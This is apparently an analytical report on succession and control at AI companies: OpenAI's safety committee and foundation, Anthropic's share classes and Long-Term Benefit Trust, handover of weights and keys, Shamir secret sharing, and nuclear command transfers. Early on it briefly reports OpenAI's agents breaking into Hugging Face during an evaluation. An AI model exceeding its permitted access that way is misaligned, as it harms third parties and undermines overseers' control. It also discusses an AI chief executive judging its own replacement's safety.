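Some evidence suggests that the committee uses its powers. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, testified at the Musk trial that it had twice formally requested delays to models and had met no resistance. He said its requests for more information had delayed releases on many other occasions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that opposed the restructuring, reports this testimony and finds it encouraging. But this cooperation doesn't show what would happen if Altman were determined to release a model that the committee wanted to stop.

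The group is more worried about what the committee knows. On June 27, 2026, before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company's responders linked suspicious activity to a particular evaluation but advised that stopping it wasn't necessary. OpenAI has not disclosed whether anyone told the committee. The committee's members work part-time, and there is no public evidence that they have their own staff to oversee the company.

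Overlapping membership weakens the foundation further. For most of the first year, Kolter was the only foundation director who didn't also sit on the company's board, and Taylor chairs both. If the company's directors refused to remove a dangerous chief executive, the foundation could in theory replace them, but its own directors would mostly be replacing themselves. Ellen Aprill, a law professor whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, thinks that sitting on the company's board makes it "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

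Delaware and California anticipated part of this problem. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) required that, within a year, at least two foundation directors, including Kolter, not sit on the company's board. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who once worked at OpenAI, to its board and safety committee. He attends the company's board meetings but has no vote there. His appointment satisfies Delaware's wording, but California's requires a "current" foundation director, which could mean someone who was already a director in 2025.

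These reforms mostly strengthen legal authority, which the board already had in 2023. They could make a future dismissal easier to defend, because directors can point to a written duty to put the mission first. But they don't oblige engineers, suppliers or investors to accept whoever the directors appoint. The company filed confidentially for a stock-market listing in June 2026, and Not For Private Gain has asked it to confirm that the foundation's powers would remain in force after it.

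### Who would take over now

More than a dozen OpenAI executives left in the first eight months of 2026, according to *Керівники OpenAI звільняються з компанії* (Сизов, 2026). Some left because of their health and others because of a reorganization. Fidji Simo, one of the most senior, stepped down in July after a medical leave, and *Greg Brockman Takes Over OpenAI Product Business After Fidji Simo’s Departure* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that Brockman took over the ChatGPT business. A top safety and policy executive was due to leave the same month. In August the revenue chief, Denise Dresser, left after eight months, and the longtime chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, announced his departure. The Information's *Brockman Pushes OpenAI Toward Cybersecurity—and a Showdown Over AI Safety* reports that Brockman himself called Dresser to tell her that her time was ending.

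Brockman lost most of his management duties in 2019, when Altman became chief executive. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: OpenAI Consolidates under Brockman, pre-IPO* that Brockman now runs daily operations and answers only to Altman, and sees the changes as deliberate preparation for the listing. If Altman left suddenly, Brockman would have the resources that Meng considers necessary for a successor to take over. The same resources make a crown prince dangerous, but Brockman's record shows little sign of disloyalty, since he resigned within hours of Altman's dismissal in 2023. His loyalty creates a different risk, because if the board dismissed Altman again and Brockman also resigned, it would have to find a successor among people with much less authority over the staff.

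The California memorandum has no provision for replacing a chief executive. In an interview that Agarwal (2026) summarizes, Altman told Forbes that his own succession plan is to eventually hand the leadership of OpenAI to an AI system. A few months earlier, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman* (2025), he had said it would be shameful if another big company got an AI chief executive first.

The plan would not help the board if the chief executive died tomorrow. It could also weaken the board's authority, because human directors would keep the legal right to dismiss an AI chief executive but might depend on that same system to carry out the dismissal. Unless OpenAI changed the Preparedness Framework or designated someone else to decide, the AI system would also make the final decision on whether new models, including its own replacement, were safe to release.

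## Anthropic's written rules for control after its founders

All seven co-founders of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, still hold positions of power there. When the company went public in November 2026, it set out rules for who will control it as the co-founders leave. The rules determine who elects the directors, and the directors choose the chief executive. The rules are in force because the share offering closed on November 20 (Anthropic, 2026).

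### Five classes of stock

The public can buy Class A stock, which carries one vote per share. Class N, held mainly by business partners, has the same claim on profits but no vote, except where the law requires one. Amazon has 14.6% of all Anthropic's stock and Google has 13.4%, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), which is based on the final November prospectus. The other three classes carry votes but no claim on profits.

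The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of up to five trustees with no financial stake in the company, holds the single Class T share, which it uses to elect and remove four of the seven directors. According to Anthropic's preliminary prospectus, *Form S-1* (2026), Class T has no expiry date and no vote on matters that go to stockholders generally. Anthropic says in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that it created the trust because the legal duty to balance interests doesn't make directors directly accountable to the public.

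Zinner adds that the trust needs additional approval to fill one of its four seats. Whoever gives that approval could deny the trust a majority by withholding it.

The Founder LLC, whose members are the seven founders, holds the single Class F share. This share carries 50.1% of the vote on general stockholder matters, including the election of the other three directors. Issuing more stock doesn't dilute that vote. If the founders agree, they win even when every Class A holder votes against them. A founder could give away 98% of his or her shares and still have a say over the Class F vote, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Each founder has pledged to give away 80%.

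Class E stock goes to employees other than the founders and carries a vote only on certain limited matters, which Popular AI (2026) calls "specified protections" in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*. Employees who join a rival lose their Class E stock, according to documents filed with the prospectus (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*).

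### From seven founders to two

The trust elects its four directors however many founders remain, but control of the other three seats and of general stockholder votes changes as founders leave. A majority of the founders still in the LLC decides how to vote the Class F share, which ceases to exist once there have been fewer than three remaining founders for 90 days.

| Founders in the LLC | Founders who must agree | Who elects the other three directors | Who can defeat a stockholder proposal |
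|---|---|---|---|
| Seven or six | Four | Founders | Founders |
| Five or four | Three | Founders | Founders |
| Three | Two | Founders | Founders |
| Two, for the first 90 days | Both | Founders | Founders |
| Two, after 90 days | Class F no longer exists | Class A holders | Class A holders |

While all seven founders remain, neither they nor the trust can sell the company alone. Under Delaware law, a merger normally needs approval from both the board and the stockholders. The trust's four directors could block it on the board, and the founders could block it in the stockholder vote. Before the listing, some board decisions also needed more than a simple majority, according to *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026). If they still do and the threshold is five of seven votes, the three directors the founders elect can block those decisions too.

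Each remaining founder gains influence as others leave. Once only three are left, any two of them control 50.1% of the general vote. If those two were Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the president, one family would control that 50.1%. But the third founder would have some power over them, because he or she could start the 90-day clock by leaving the LLC. Two founders who kept outvoting the third would risk losing everything the share gives them.

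The 90-day transition window is unusual because the two remaining founders would know the exact date their power ends. They might want to amend the company's charter to preserve the share. Under Delaware law, the board must approve such an amendment before stockholders vote on it, so the trust's directors could refuse. The two founders could still pass or defeat ordinary stockholder proposals until the last day if they agreed.

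After that, Class A holders elect three directors and the trust elects four. Lichtenberg reports that each founder has about 240 million Class A shares. A rough estimate from the published percentages gives two founders about 4% of the general vote if they had kept all their stock, or less than 1% if they had given away 80% of it. New voting blocs could also form, because Class N shares generally become Class A shares when sold to an unaffiliated buyer. Someone who bought both Amazon's and Google's stakes would have roughly 30% of the vote.

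When the Class F share ends, the board's staggered three-year terms also begin, so only about a third of the directors will face election each year. KSL notes that companies once used staggered boards to slow hostile takeovers, but large American companies have mostly abandoned them for annual elections. Delaware law normally protects directors on a staggered board from removal without cause. If one of the three Class A seats comes up each year, a buyer with most of the votes would need three annual meetings to fill them all, and would still have only a minority of the board.

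Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left. "Run" is a little strong, since Popular AI reports that the prospectus denies the trustees any authority over strategy or day-to-day management. The trustees would choose most of the people who appoint the chief executive, which would give them a great deal of power during a succession but much less at other times.

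### A split among the founders

Suppose all seven founders are still in the LLC when the board dismisses Dario Amodei as chief executive. Four founders want him back and three don't. The four can cast the entire 50.1%, so at the next election they can fill three seats with his supporters. They still can't reinstate him, because the trust's four directors outnumber those three. OpenAI was in roughly this position in November 2023, when the directors had the votes to keep Altman out but gave way because of pressure from the staff.

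TIME reports that Anthropic's investors and customers asked at the time whether the same thing could happen there, and that Brian Israel, one of the company's lawyers, told them it couldn't. That was easier to believe when the trust elected few directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), an article by Anthropic's outside lawyers on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, says the trust would begin by electing one of five directors. The trust now elects four of seven, so its directors could lawfully dismiss a popular chief executive, and nothing in the share structure obliges the staff to accept the decision.

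Now suppose that one of Amodei's four supporters dies before the next election. The other six founders are deadlocked three against three, so the Class F share votes in the same proportions as the Class A shares. If 60% of the Class A votes go to one candidate, 60% of the Class F votes do too, and the candidate wins with 60% of the total. Class A holders would therefore decide the election, although the prospectus warns them that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote.

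This rule keeps a divided group of founders from paralyzing stockholder votes. It also gives both factions a reason to compromise if neither trusts the public. But a faction that expects the public to take its side gains by refusing to compromise. Whenever the number of founders is even, half of them can force a deadlock.

The founders' own Class A shares would count in a deadlock, and so would the shares of two charities. Rijo reports that Dario Amodei votes the charities' shares under proxies that they can't revoke. Those votes make little difference while the founders agree, but they might matter a lot in a close contest among Class A holders, depending on how many shares the charities have. If the proxies are personal to Amodei, he would keep them after losing his job.

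### A trust with empty seats

Zinner explains that existing trustees appoint new ones by majority vote after notifying the board's nominating and governance committee, and that trustees serve one-year terms they can renew indefinitely. The trust's power over the board exempts Anthropic from the usual Nasdaq requirement that this committee be independent, and Daniela Amodei sits on it. A founder will therefore normally hear about a new trustee before the appointment takes effect, though notice alone doesn't confer a veto.

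In 2026 the trust was often short of members. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, left it in August to become an Anthropic executive. Two of the five seats were empty until Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist, joined in October, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*. If the trustees elect directors by majority vote, as they elect new trustees, two of the three remaining trustees could have chosen most of Anthropic's board during those months.

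The trust had the right to a majority on the board, but it went without one for about five months because it was slow to fill a seat. Jay Kreps, one of the trust's directors, resigned in May 2026, and loops (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that the trust had not replaced him by October 7. That left the trust with three of the six directors. The charter then in force let the chief executive break ties if he was a director and had no conflict of interest, so the trust's directors could not have outvoted the other three on an ordinary question if Dario Amodei sided against them. He would presumably have had a conflict in a vote on his own dismissal, but a tie would still have left him in his job.

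A worse case would be four trustees leaving within a few months. If appointments need only a majority of the trustees still serving, the last one could choose the other four, and could perhaps fill the trust's board seats first. Anyone who wanted to take over Anthropic would then need to persuade or threaten only one person. If appointments need a majority of all five positions, the last trustee couldn't appoint anyone. The trust's directors would normally stay on until someone replaced them, but as they resigned or died, the directors elected by the founders would become the majority. A court can ordinarily appoint a trustee when a trust can't fill its own vacancies, though probably not within days.

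Which of these would happen depends on the trust agreement, which Anthropic kept private for about three years. On October 22, 2026, *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article that Bilanz published in German, still reported that the trust operated under undisclosed rules. According to Rijo, Anthropic filed its trust and founder agreements as exhibits to the prospectus four days later.

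While the agreement was secret, outsiders couldn't know how many trustees had to take part in a decision or how large a majority of stockholders was needed to override them. They also couldn't tell whether the trust was free to choose any director. The charter mentioned a separate voting agreement, which loops thought might oblige the trust to make certain appointments.

### Whether founders and employees can overrule the trust

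Mowshowitz also concludes from the prospectus that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. The Class F share isn't enough for this, because it gives the founders no vote on the trust's four directors. The claim must therefore rest on some separate power to change or end the trust.

From the start, a sufficiently large majority of stockholders has been able to amend the trust's terms without the trustees' consent, as the Harvard Law School Forum article explained in 2023. The article called this power a failsafe and said the required majority would grow as the technology became more powerful. The LessWrong post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* raised the concern that investors could override the trustees. The override wasn't in the company's charter. When loops examined the version in force shortly before the listing, the Class T share could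 be turned into ordinary stock only with the trust's consent, so the override had to be in the trust agreement.

Outside investors would find it hard to overrule the trust now, because Amazon and Google have no general vote and the founders hold most of the votes. Anthropic could sensibly require the employees' consent instead, and a class of stock that votes only on a few protected matters would be a natural way to do that. Mowshowitz's claim is therefore plausible, and he made it after reading the whole filing closely. But the short descriptions of Class E in the *Form S-1* and by Popular AI don't establish that employees vote on overruling the trust, or how many of them would have to agree.

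If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic has turned something like the OpenAI staff revolt into a legal procedure. Employees who opposed the trust could vote with the founders to overrule it, without threatening to resign. They would also lose their vote if they left for a rival. The procedure wouldn't help employees who wanted to overrule the founders, because they would need the founders' consent, and many would be voting in view of the people who decide their promotions.

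The trust's majority would then be conditional for as long as Class F exists. Its directors could dismiss a chief executive whom either the staff or most of the other founders opposed, but would have trouble dismissing one whom both groups still supported. Once the founders have gone, there may be nobody who can overrule the trustees, unless the agreement passes that power to Class A holders.

### If the trust loses its share

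The Class T share won't expire, but it could still cease to exist or pass to someone else. KSL, quoting the filing, reports that Anthropic has planned for both in order to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change".

The general vote elects every director the trust doesn't elect. If the Class T share disappeared while the founders still had their special share, the founders would presumably elect all seven directors. They therefore have the most to gain from ending the trust, which is a good reason to require somebody else's consent. If both special shares were gone, Class A holders would elect the whole board, in three staggered groups. A buyer with most of the votes could fill two or three seats at the first annual meeting and would have a majority after the second, so the staggered terms would delay a takeover by about a year but not prevent it.

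Someone outside the trust who acquired the Class T share would get four board seats at once. KSL reports that the directors would still have to follow the provisions on Anthropic's public benefit purpose, even if the new holder had no commitment to it. This protection depends on someone being willing to sue. The listing made suing easier by lowering the minimum holding required from 2% of the company, worth tens of billions of dollars, to about 24,000 shares at the offering price. A court would still judge the directors' decision by a lenient standard.

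### The comparison with Ben & Jerry's

In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, the legal scholars Fried and Reiter (2026) criticize Anthropic and OpenAI for relying on what they call self-appointed mission guardians. Investors didn't choose these people, who can decide how much profit to give up for the mission. Fried and Reiter found only one earlier company that had tried this, the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's.

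When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to independent directors who would choose their own successors and could override Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. Disagreements stayed private for about two decades. In 2021 the independent directors announced, against Unilever's wishes, that they would not renew the license of the company that sold the ice cream in Israel. Gioino, who interviewed Fried about the paper, writes that seven American states responded by selling almost $1 billion in pension investments, and that Unilever's market value fell by $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months.

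In 2022 Unilever overrode the directors and gave the Israeli company the permanent right to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories it controls. The directors had tried to prevent this. Unilever later split off its whole ice-cream business.

The fall in Unilever's value is weak evidence, because it includes the effect of everything else that happened to the company in those months. The damage to the directors' own cause is stronger evidence. Unilever couldn't easily remove them, so it found a way to bypass them. Fried thinks the OpenAI directors who dismissed Altman failed in the same way, since Altman stayed and the people most concerned about safety left. Fried told Gioino that anyone designing such a body should "imagine successors who are not as congenial" as its present members.

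Fried nevertheless preferred Anthropic's arrangement to OpenAI's because investors could end the trust and remove its directors, a power he called a kill switch. He expected that trustees who knew about it would push the company but back down before investors lost patience. He said this in June 2026, before the listing. If the founders and employees now hold the kill switch, it may still restrain the trustees, but it gives outside investors little protection. If it stops working when the founders leave, the trustees will be hardest to remove at the stage Fried worries about most, when nobody who designed the trust is still there.

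Anthropic's trustees are also less able to do what the Ben & Jerry's directors did, because they can't cancel a contract or withdraw a product themselves. They would have to find directors willing to do so, and the law requires those directors to consider stockholders' financial interests as well as the mission. The opposite danger is that trustees who know others can overrule them may never object to anything. The trust would then look stable but have no effect.

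### Who the trustees are

Frazier (2026), in *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*, discusses with the law professor Roberto Tallarita what could make a company's commitment to safety last when it conflicts sharply with profit. At Anthropic, a lot depends on the trustees' character. They appoint and reappoint one another, so a complacent majority could choose complacent successors indefinitely, and the purposes they serve could drift without anyone breaking a rule. Few people could take them to court. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, another LessWrong post, quotes a passage that lets the company and groups of stockholders who have held enough stock for long enough enforce the trust agreement, but doesn't mention the public.

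Anthropic replies that the trustees have no reason to favor profit. When it announced that the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke was joining the trust, Anthropic (2026) described the trustees as independent of management and investors, with no equity in the company. This removes the most obvious temptation, but trustees can still have other ties to the company. Anthropic's executives picked the first trustees, and Cuéllar went straight from the trust to a senior job at the company it oversees. He may have been an excellent trustee, but others might hesitate to oppose managers who could hire them later. A rule against taking such jobs for a few years after leaving the trust would address this with few drawbacks.

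Mowshowitz has a different complaint, that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Its chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, and Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank. The other two members are Bernanke and Stubbs, who advises the government on defense and technology. The criticism is fair by Anthropic's own standard, because the *Form S-1* puts AI safety first among the kinds of expertise that trustees should have, and none of the four has made a career in it.

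How much the trustees' technical knowledge matters depends on what they have to decide. Bernanke has plenty of experience running institutions through a crisis, which may be more useful than technical knowledge for choosing a chairman's replacement or staying calm while two people claim to be chief executive. But if a new chief executive told the board that a model was safe and the company's own researchers privately disagreed, trustees who couldn't follow the argument wouldn't know whether their directors were doing their job. The board's safety and risk committee may not be much help, since in October 2026 its members were the chief executive of a drug company and a former White House official. By appointing Christiano, the OpenAI Foundation gained at least one director who could assess such a dispute himself. Anthropic's trust still had a vacant seat in November and could make a similar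 appointment, though the other four trustees could outvote the newcomer.

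## Handing over model weights, keys and computing power

A board, a trust or a group of founders can choose who runs an AI company, but that person can't do much without access to the system. Somebody has to give her the model weights, the cryptographic keys and the use of the data centers, and take them away from whoever had them before. A cryptographic key is a long secret number that unlocks encrypted data or proves that a message came from a particular person. Handing over a key may not end the previous holder's access, because they may have kept a copy.

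### The order of the steps

A safe handover has six steps. Mistakes in their order usually leave the system with two holders or with none.

| Step | What the staff do | What a mistake causes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Inventory | List every copy of the weights, every key and every administrator account | The old holder keeps a way in that nobody listed: two holders |
| 2. Authenticate | Confirm with the board that this person is the one it appointed | An impostor gets the access and the real successor gets nothing |
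| 3. Activate | Switch on the successor's credentials and test them | If revocation comes first and the new credentials fail: no holder |
| 4. Revoke | Switch off the old credentials | If this comes late: two holders |
| 5. Verify | Try the old credentials and check that they fail | The old holder still has access and nobody suspects it: two holders |
| 6. Record | Write down who holds what, and tell suppliers and staff | Suppliers go on obeying the old holder, and the next inventory starts from a wrong list |

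The inventory is probably the easiest step to do badly. It has to include backups, cloud accounts and any credentials that AI agents use. If the cloud account still sends password resets to the old chief executive's phone, he can get back in after the board locks him out. Even the US government has lost track of important credentials. The Washington Examiner's *‘Nuclear football’ system shrugs off Trump’s norms-breaking* reports that General Hugh Shelton, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that President Clinton's card of nuclear codes was missing for months before Clinton admitted having lost it.

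A company replacing an executive can activate the new credentials first, which gives both executives access for a time, or revoke the old ones first, which risks leaving neither with access. If the executives trust each other, the overlap is safer, because an hour of shared access does no harm and a gap could stop the whole company working. After a hostile dismissal, a short gap is safer, because an hour may be long enough for the old executive to copy the weights. The company can mostly avoid the choice by issuing the new credentials in advance but leaving them inactive, then activating them at the same moment it revokes the old ones.

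The successor should verify the weights as well as the credentials, and can do so by comparing the model's cryptographic fingerprint, a short number computed from the whole file, with the one the company recorded after training. If anyone has altered a single weight, the fingerprints won't match. This check can't reveal a hidden disposition that the model already had when the company recorded the fingerprint.

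A company can revoke access to computing power but not to copied weights, so a new chief executive who suspects her predecessor took a copy should worry about which data centers he could run it on. Revoking his login may not stop work he has already started. In the opening example, thousands of copies of the model were still following the previous day's instructions, and somebody would have to find those copies and decide which to stop.

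### Splitting a key among several people

If one person has the only copy of a key, it may be lost when she dies. Giving copies to several people prevents this but lets any of them act alone. In *How to Share a Secret*, the cryptographer Adi Shamir (1979) starts from a puzzle about eleven scientists who want to lock up their documents so that the cabinet opens only when at least six scientists are present. They would need 462 ordinary locks, and each scientist would have to carry 252 keys.

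Shamir's threshold scheme divides a secret into n shares so that any k of them recover it and k − 1 reveal nothing about it. It works because two points determine a straight line, three determine a parabola, and so on. To let any two of three people recover the secret, the company encodes it as the point where a line crosses the vertical axis and gives each person one other point on the line.

Suppose the secret is 7. The company picks a random slope, say 5, and computes f(x) = 7 + 5x modulo 17, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 17. The first person gets f(1) = 12, the second gets f(2) = 0 and the third gets f(3) = 5.

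The first two people can recover the secret by working out the slope. Between their points the value changes by 0 − 12 = −12, or 5 modulo 17. Going back one step from the first share gives 12 − 5 = 7. The second and third people also find a slope of 5, and going back two steps from 0 gives −10, or 7 modulo 17. For the first and third, the value changes by −7, or 10 modulo 17, over two steps, so the slope is again 5 and the secret is 7.

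One share alone doesn't help anyone find the secret. The first person knows that the line passes through 12, but there is exactly one such line for each of the 17 possible secrets, and all of them are equally likely. She could try all 17, so real schemes use enormous prime numbers to make the number of possibilities too large. A company would normally encrypt the weights and split the much shorter key, rather than split the weights themselves.

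### Changing the holders

When one of the three people leaves, the company can issue new shares of the same secret by choosing a new slope. With f(x) = 7 + 9x modulo 17, the shares become 16, 8 and 0.

| Holder | Old share | New share |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 16 |
| Second | 0 | 8 |
| Third | 5 | 0 |

Old shares don't work with new ones. Combining the first holder's old share, 12, with the second holder's new share, 8, would give 16 instead of 7. Shamir recommends changing the shares often so that a thief who steals one share this year and another next year can't use them together.

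However, two former holders who kept 12 and 0 can still recover 7. So can one former holder and a current one who never destroyed her old share. Shamir writes that a departing executive's share is gone only when the executive has made it inaccessible "even to himself", and the company can't easily check that. The company must therefore replace the key itself, encrypt the weights again with the new one and destroy every copy that the old key can open. Even then, anyone who took an encrypted copy earlier can open it with the old key, and anyone who took an unencrypted copy doesn't need a key.

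Splitting the key also does little to protect a model in use, because the chips normally work with unencrypted weights. An administrator who controls the machines running the model might copy the weights without asking anyone who holds part of the key. The approval rule therefore has to cover copying, moving and changing the weights, as well as unlocking the stored file.

Shamir also describes a version that gives more shares to more important people. If any three shares can sign a company's checks, the president might get three, each vice president two and each other executive one, so that the president could sign alone. This is convenient while the president stays, but equal shares are better for succession, because a president who left with all three shares could still sign, and one who died would take three shares out of use at once.

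### How many people should have to agree

A threshold must be low enough that the holders can act when some are away, and high enough that a few dishonest ones can't act alone. Suppose a company has five holders. In one calculation, each has a 10% chance of being absent when needed. In another, each has a 10% chance of being corrupt, meaning willing to act for somebody with no right to the key.

| Holders who must act | Enough are present | Enough are corrupt to misuse the key |
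|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 99.95% | 8.15% |
| 3 of 5 | 99.14% | 0.86% |
| 4 of 5 | 91.85% | 0.05% |

Requiring three of the five holders to agree looks like the best compromise. Raising the threshold from two to three makes misuse about a tenth as likely and lowers availability by less than one percentage point. Raising it from three to four reduces the risk of misuse by another 0.8 percentage points but leaves the company locked out about one time in twelve. Corrupt holders can also do harm by refusing to act. When four must agree, any two can block the rest, and the chance of having at least two corrupt holders is 8.15%. For five people, Shamir's suggestion for a robust scheme also gives a threshold of three.

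These figures assume that each holder's absence or corruption is independent of the others', which is doubtful in a crisis. Suppose that half of each holder's 10% risk of absence comes from emergencies that keep all five away at once, such as a network failure at the company where they all work. The chance that fewer than three are present then rises from 0.86% to about 5.1%. The same arithmetic applies to corruption if half the risk comes from a single faction or employer that can pressure all five.

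A succession dispute can lead all the key holders to side with the same claimant. If OpenAI's directors had needed three of five employees to unlock something in November 2023, all five might have signed the letter demanding Altman's return. The holders could sincerely believe that the other claimant was the rightful one, and a threshold scheme can't check whether they are right.

Key holders from different organizations are less likely to fail for the same reason. A company might choose one director, one trustee, one senior engineer, one outside lawyer and one independent evaluator. Shamir thought threshold schemes ideal for "mutually suspicious individuals with conflicting interests", but he also warned that each member's veto could paralyze the group. Outsiders who rarely meet would also be slow to respond if the model had to be stopped within minutes. It would make sense to let one person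 stop the system but require several to restart it, copy the weights or change the list of holders.

### American nuclear authority at noon on inauguration day

The United States transfers control of its nuclear weapons on a fixed date and almost instantly. Only the president can authorize their use, and neither Congress nor the military has to agree, as the Congressional Research Service explains. A military aide stays close to the president with a briefcase called the football, which contains war plans and communications equipment but no launch button. To give an order, the president would identify himself to officers at the Pentagon with codes from a card called the biscuit.

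Normally the outgoing president's aide hands the nuclear briefcase to the incoming president's aide at noon on January 20, while both presidents are at the ceremony. NTI's *Risky Business* described the same plan for 2025. In 2021 Donald Trump left for Florida about three hours before Joe Biden took office, taking a briefcase and his authentication card because he was still president. According to AFP's *Delicate dance* (2021), this was the first presidential transfer with a second active briefcase, which an officer kept near Biden in Washington.

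The handover from Trump to Biden involved two nuclear briefcases, but only one man could command at a time. KION's *How Trump will hand off the ‘nuclear football’ to Biden*, published before the ceremony, quoted the political scientist Vipin Narang, who said that Biden's card would not be valid at 11:59 and Trump's would not be valid at 12:01. Biden was likely to get his card that morning, at a briefing on how to use it. The government could therefore authenticate Biden and deliver his credentials in advance, so that only the switch of authority had to happen at noon. The aide with Trump was then to leave him and take the briefcase back to Washington.

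Experts disagree about whether the outgoing president's nuclear codes stop working at noon. Stephen Schwartz, a nuclear weapons specialist, said in a CNN article republished by KION that they become invalid automatically. The journalist Garrett Graff told Coffee or Die Magazine that the president's authority expires, not the codes. He said a former president could read out a correct code and the officers would still refuse because they would know he was no longer president. If an AI company relied on people to refuse such orders, the protection would fail whenever the person receiving the order hadn't heard about the change or didn't accept it. Switching off the old credentials is safer, and a company can do both.

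Nothing appears to have gone wrong in 2021, but outsiders know little about how the system performed. A New York Times article in the NZ Herald reported that the Pentagon didn't discuss its preparations and that nobody had tried such a transfer at that distance. Scott Sagan, a Stanford scholar of nuclear command, saw no technical reason the transfer shouldn't work but thought Trump's absence added some risk.

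Physical custody had been less secure two weeks earlier, on January 6, when a mob broke into the Capitol and an officer carrying the vice president's briefcase followed Mike Pence down a staircase as he escaped (Burr, 2025). Someone who seized the briefcase would presumably still have needed valid codes to pass as the president.

The noon switch also does not restrain the outgoing president before then. After the attack on the Capitol, House Speaker Nancy Pelosi asked the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, General Mark Milley, how the military could prevent an unstable president from ordering a strike. Milley did not commit to removing Trump from the chain of command, and the New York Times noted that doing so would have been illegal unless Trump lost his powers first. An AI company's board has more freedom, and could require a second person to approve any copying or retraining of the model during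 a departing executive's last weeks.

### The Soviet terminals in 1991

The Soviet Union had a similar briefcase but a much less reliable way of transferring nuclear command. The president, the defense minister and the chief of the General Staff each had a terminal. In August 1991, senior officials tried to overthrow President Mikhail Gorbachev while he was on vacation at Foros, in Crimea. *Adventures of the "Nuclear Briefcase"* (Tsypkin, 2004) translates testimony that prosecutors collected from the officers on duty.

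At 4:32 p.m. on August 18, the officers with Gorbachev's terminal lost their connections to him and to Moscow. They could still reach a nearby exchange by radio telephone, but it stopped answering after five o'clock. Moscow first attributed the break to a landslide. The next morning, guards turned away the officers due to take over the watch. The General Staff then ordered the terminal back to Moscow, and the crew flew it there that evening with its memory erased. Gorbachev regained control only when he returned to the capital in the early hours of August 22, according to The Moscow Times' *Whose Nuclear Button?*.

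The plotters had disconnected Gorbachev without connecting a successor. Under Soviet succession rules, Vice President Gennady Yanaev should have received a working backup terminal if Gorbachev had left office, but Tsypkin finds no evidence that he received one. Only the military could activate the terminal, and Tsypkin argues that several commanders didn't want to give it to a man who was drunk throughout the coup and might soon lose.

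The other two terminals belonged to supporters of the coup, Defense Minister Dmitry Yazov and General Mikhail Moiseyev. Tsypkin reports that operators in Moscow deactivated both, and that the heads of the rocket forces, air force and navy apparently agreed to keep the plotters from giving orders to the nuclear forces. Moiseyev later said he had made all three terminals useless by changing the codes himself. Both accounts may be partly true, but Moiseyev had an obvious reason to claim credit for keeping the weapons safe.

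Accounts also conflict on whether a launch required the president's terminal. The colonel in charge of the system testified that nobody could operate it without that terminal. Yet the head of the Soviet military-industrial commission believed that the General Staff could launch a retaliatory strike without the president, and the prosecutors concluded that the generals had been in control all along. *Whose Nuclear Button?* explains the conflict by distinguishing authorizing controls, such as the briefcase, from the enabling codes that let crews fire the missiles. A president could have the briefcase while the generals had the codes. The head of an AI company would be in the same position as that president if she had the right to approve a training run but only the engineers could start or stop one.

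Tsypkin thinks the technical safeguards worked and the weakness was political. The KGB, the Soviet security service, ran Gorbachev's communications and could cut them off, and the officers responsible for the terminal accepted this. Later Russian presidents put their guards and communications under an agency separate from the KGB's main successor. Whoever runs an AI company's login system is a similar weak point, because that person can disconnect every other holder without touching a key.

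Senator Sam Nunn asked Gorbachev about control of the weapons on September 2 and was not reassured, according to the National Security Archive (2021). Time reported that Western intelligence agencies lost track of one of the terminals for a while before locating it at the Defense Ministry.

In the second Soviet handover, on December 25, Gorbachev was to resign on television at 7 p.m., and the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, was then to come to Gorbachev's office to collect the briefcase and the two colonels who guarded it. O'Clery (2016) writes that Yeltsin's petulance and Gorbachev's pride upset the arrangements at the last minute. Gorbachev signed a decree transferring authority over the weapons, but Yeltsin didn't come. The new defense minister, Yevgeny Shaposhnikov, took part in the transfer instead, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gorbachev Steps Down* (1991).

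Later accounts are less consistent. In *Whose Nuclear Button?*, the briefcase apparently passes directly from one president to the other. According to Shaposhnikov's obituary in The Moscow Times (2020), he carried it between them, but on December 26. The Los Angeles Times report is the best evidence for the date, because it describes how a journalist asked Shaposhnikov on the evening of December 25 who had the button and he replied, "In dependable hands."

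The December handover succeeded even though the two men disliked each other and the ceremony did not go as planned. A decree established who had authority, the outgoing president accepted it, and someone both sides would deal with was available to carry the briefcase. In August, by contrast, the defense minister and the vice president had sided with the plotters. An AI company might similarly name a neutral person to deliver credentials if the old and new chief executives won't meet.

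Sources disagree about how many terminals a launch required. O'Clery writes that any one of the three was enough to authorize a launch, though only the president could do so lawfully. Time wrote in 1992 that Yeltsin's terminal worked only together with Shaposhnikov's, and that the third could replace either. If Time was right, post-Soviet Russia had something close to a two-of-three threshold scheme. It gave less protection than such a scheme normally would, because two of the three terminals were usually with the Defense Ministry.

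### The internet's root key

The internet's root signing key is a better-documented example, with no rival claimants. The Domain Name System converts names such as example.org into numerical addresses. Servers called resolvers look up these addresses for users and can check digital signatures to detect forged answers. Each level of the system authenticates the signing keys of the level below it, starting from the root key. ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates the system, manages this key through its IANA functions.

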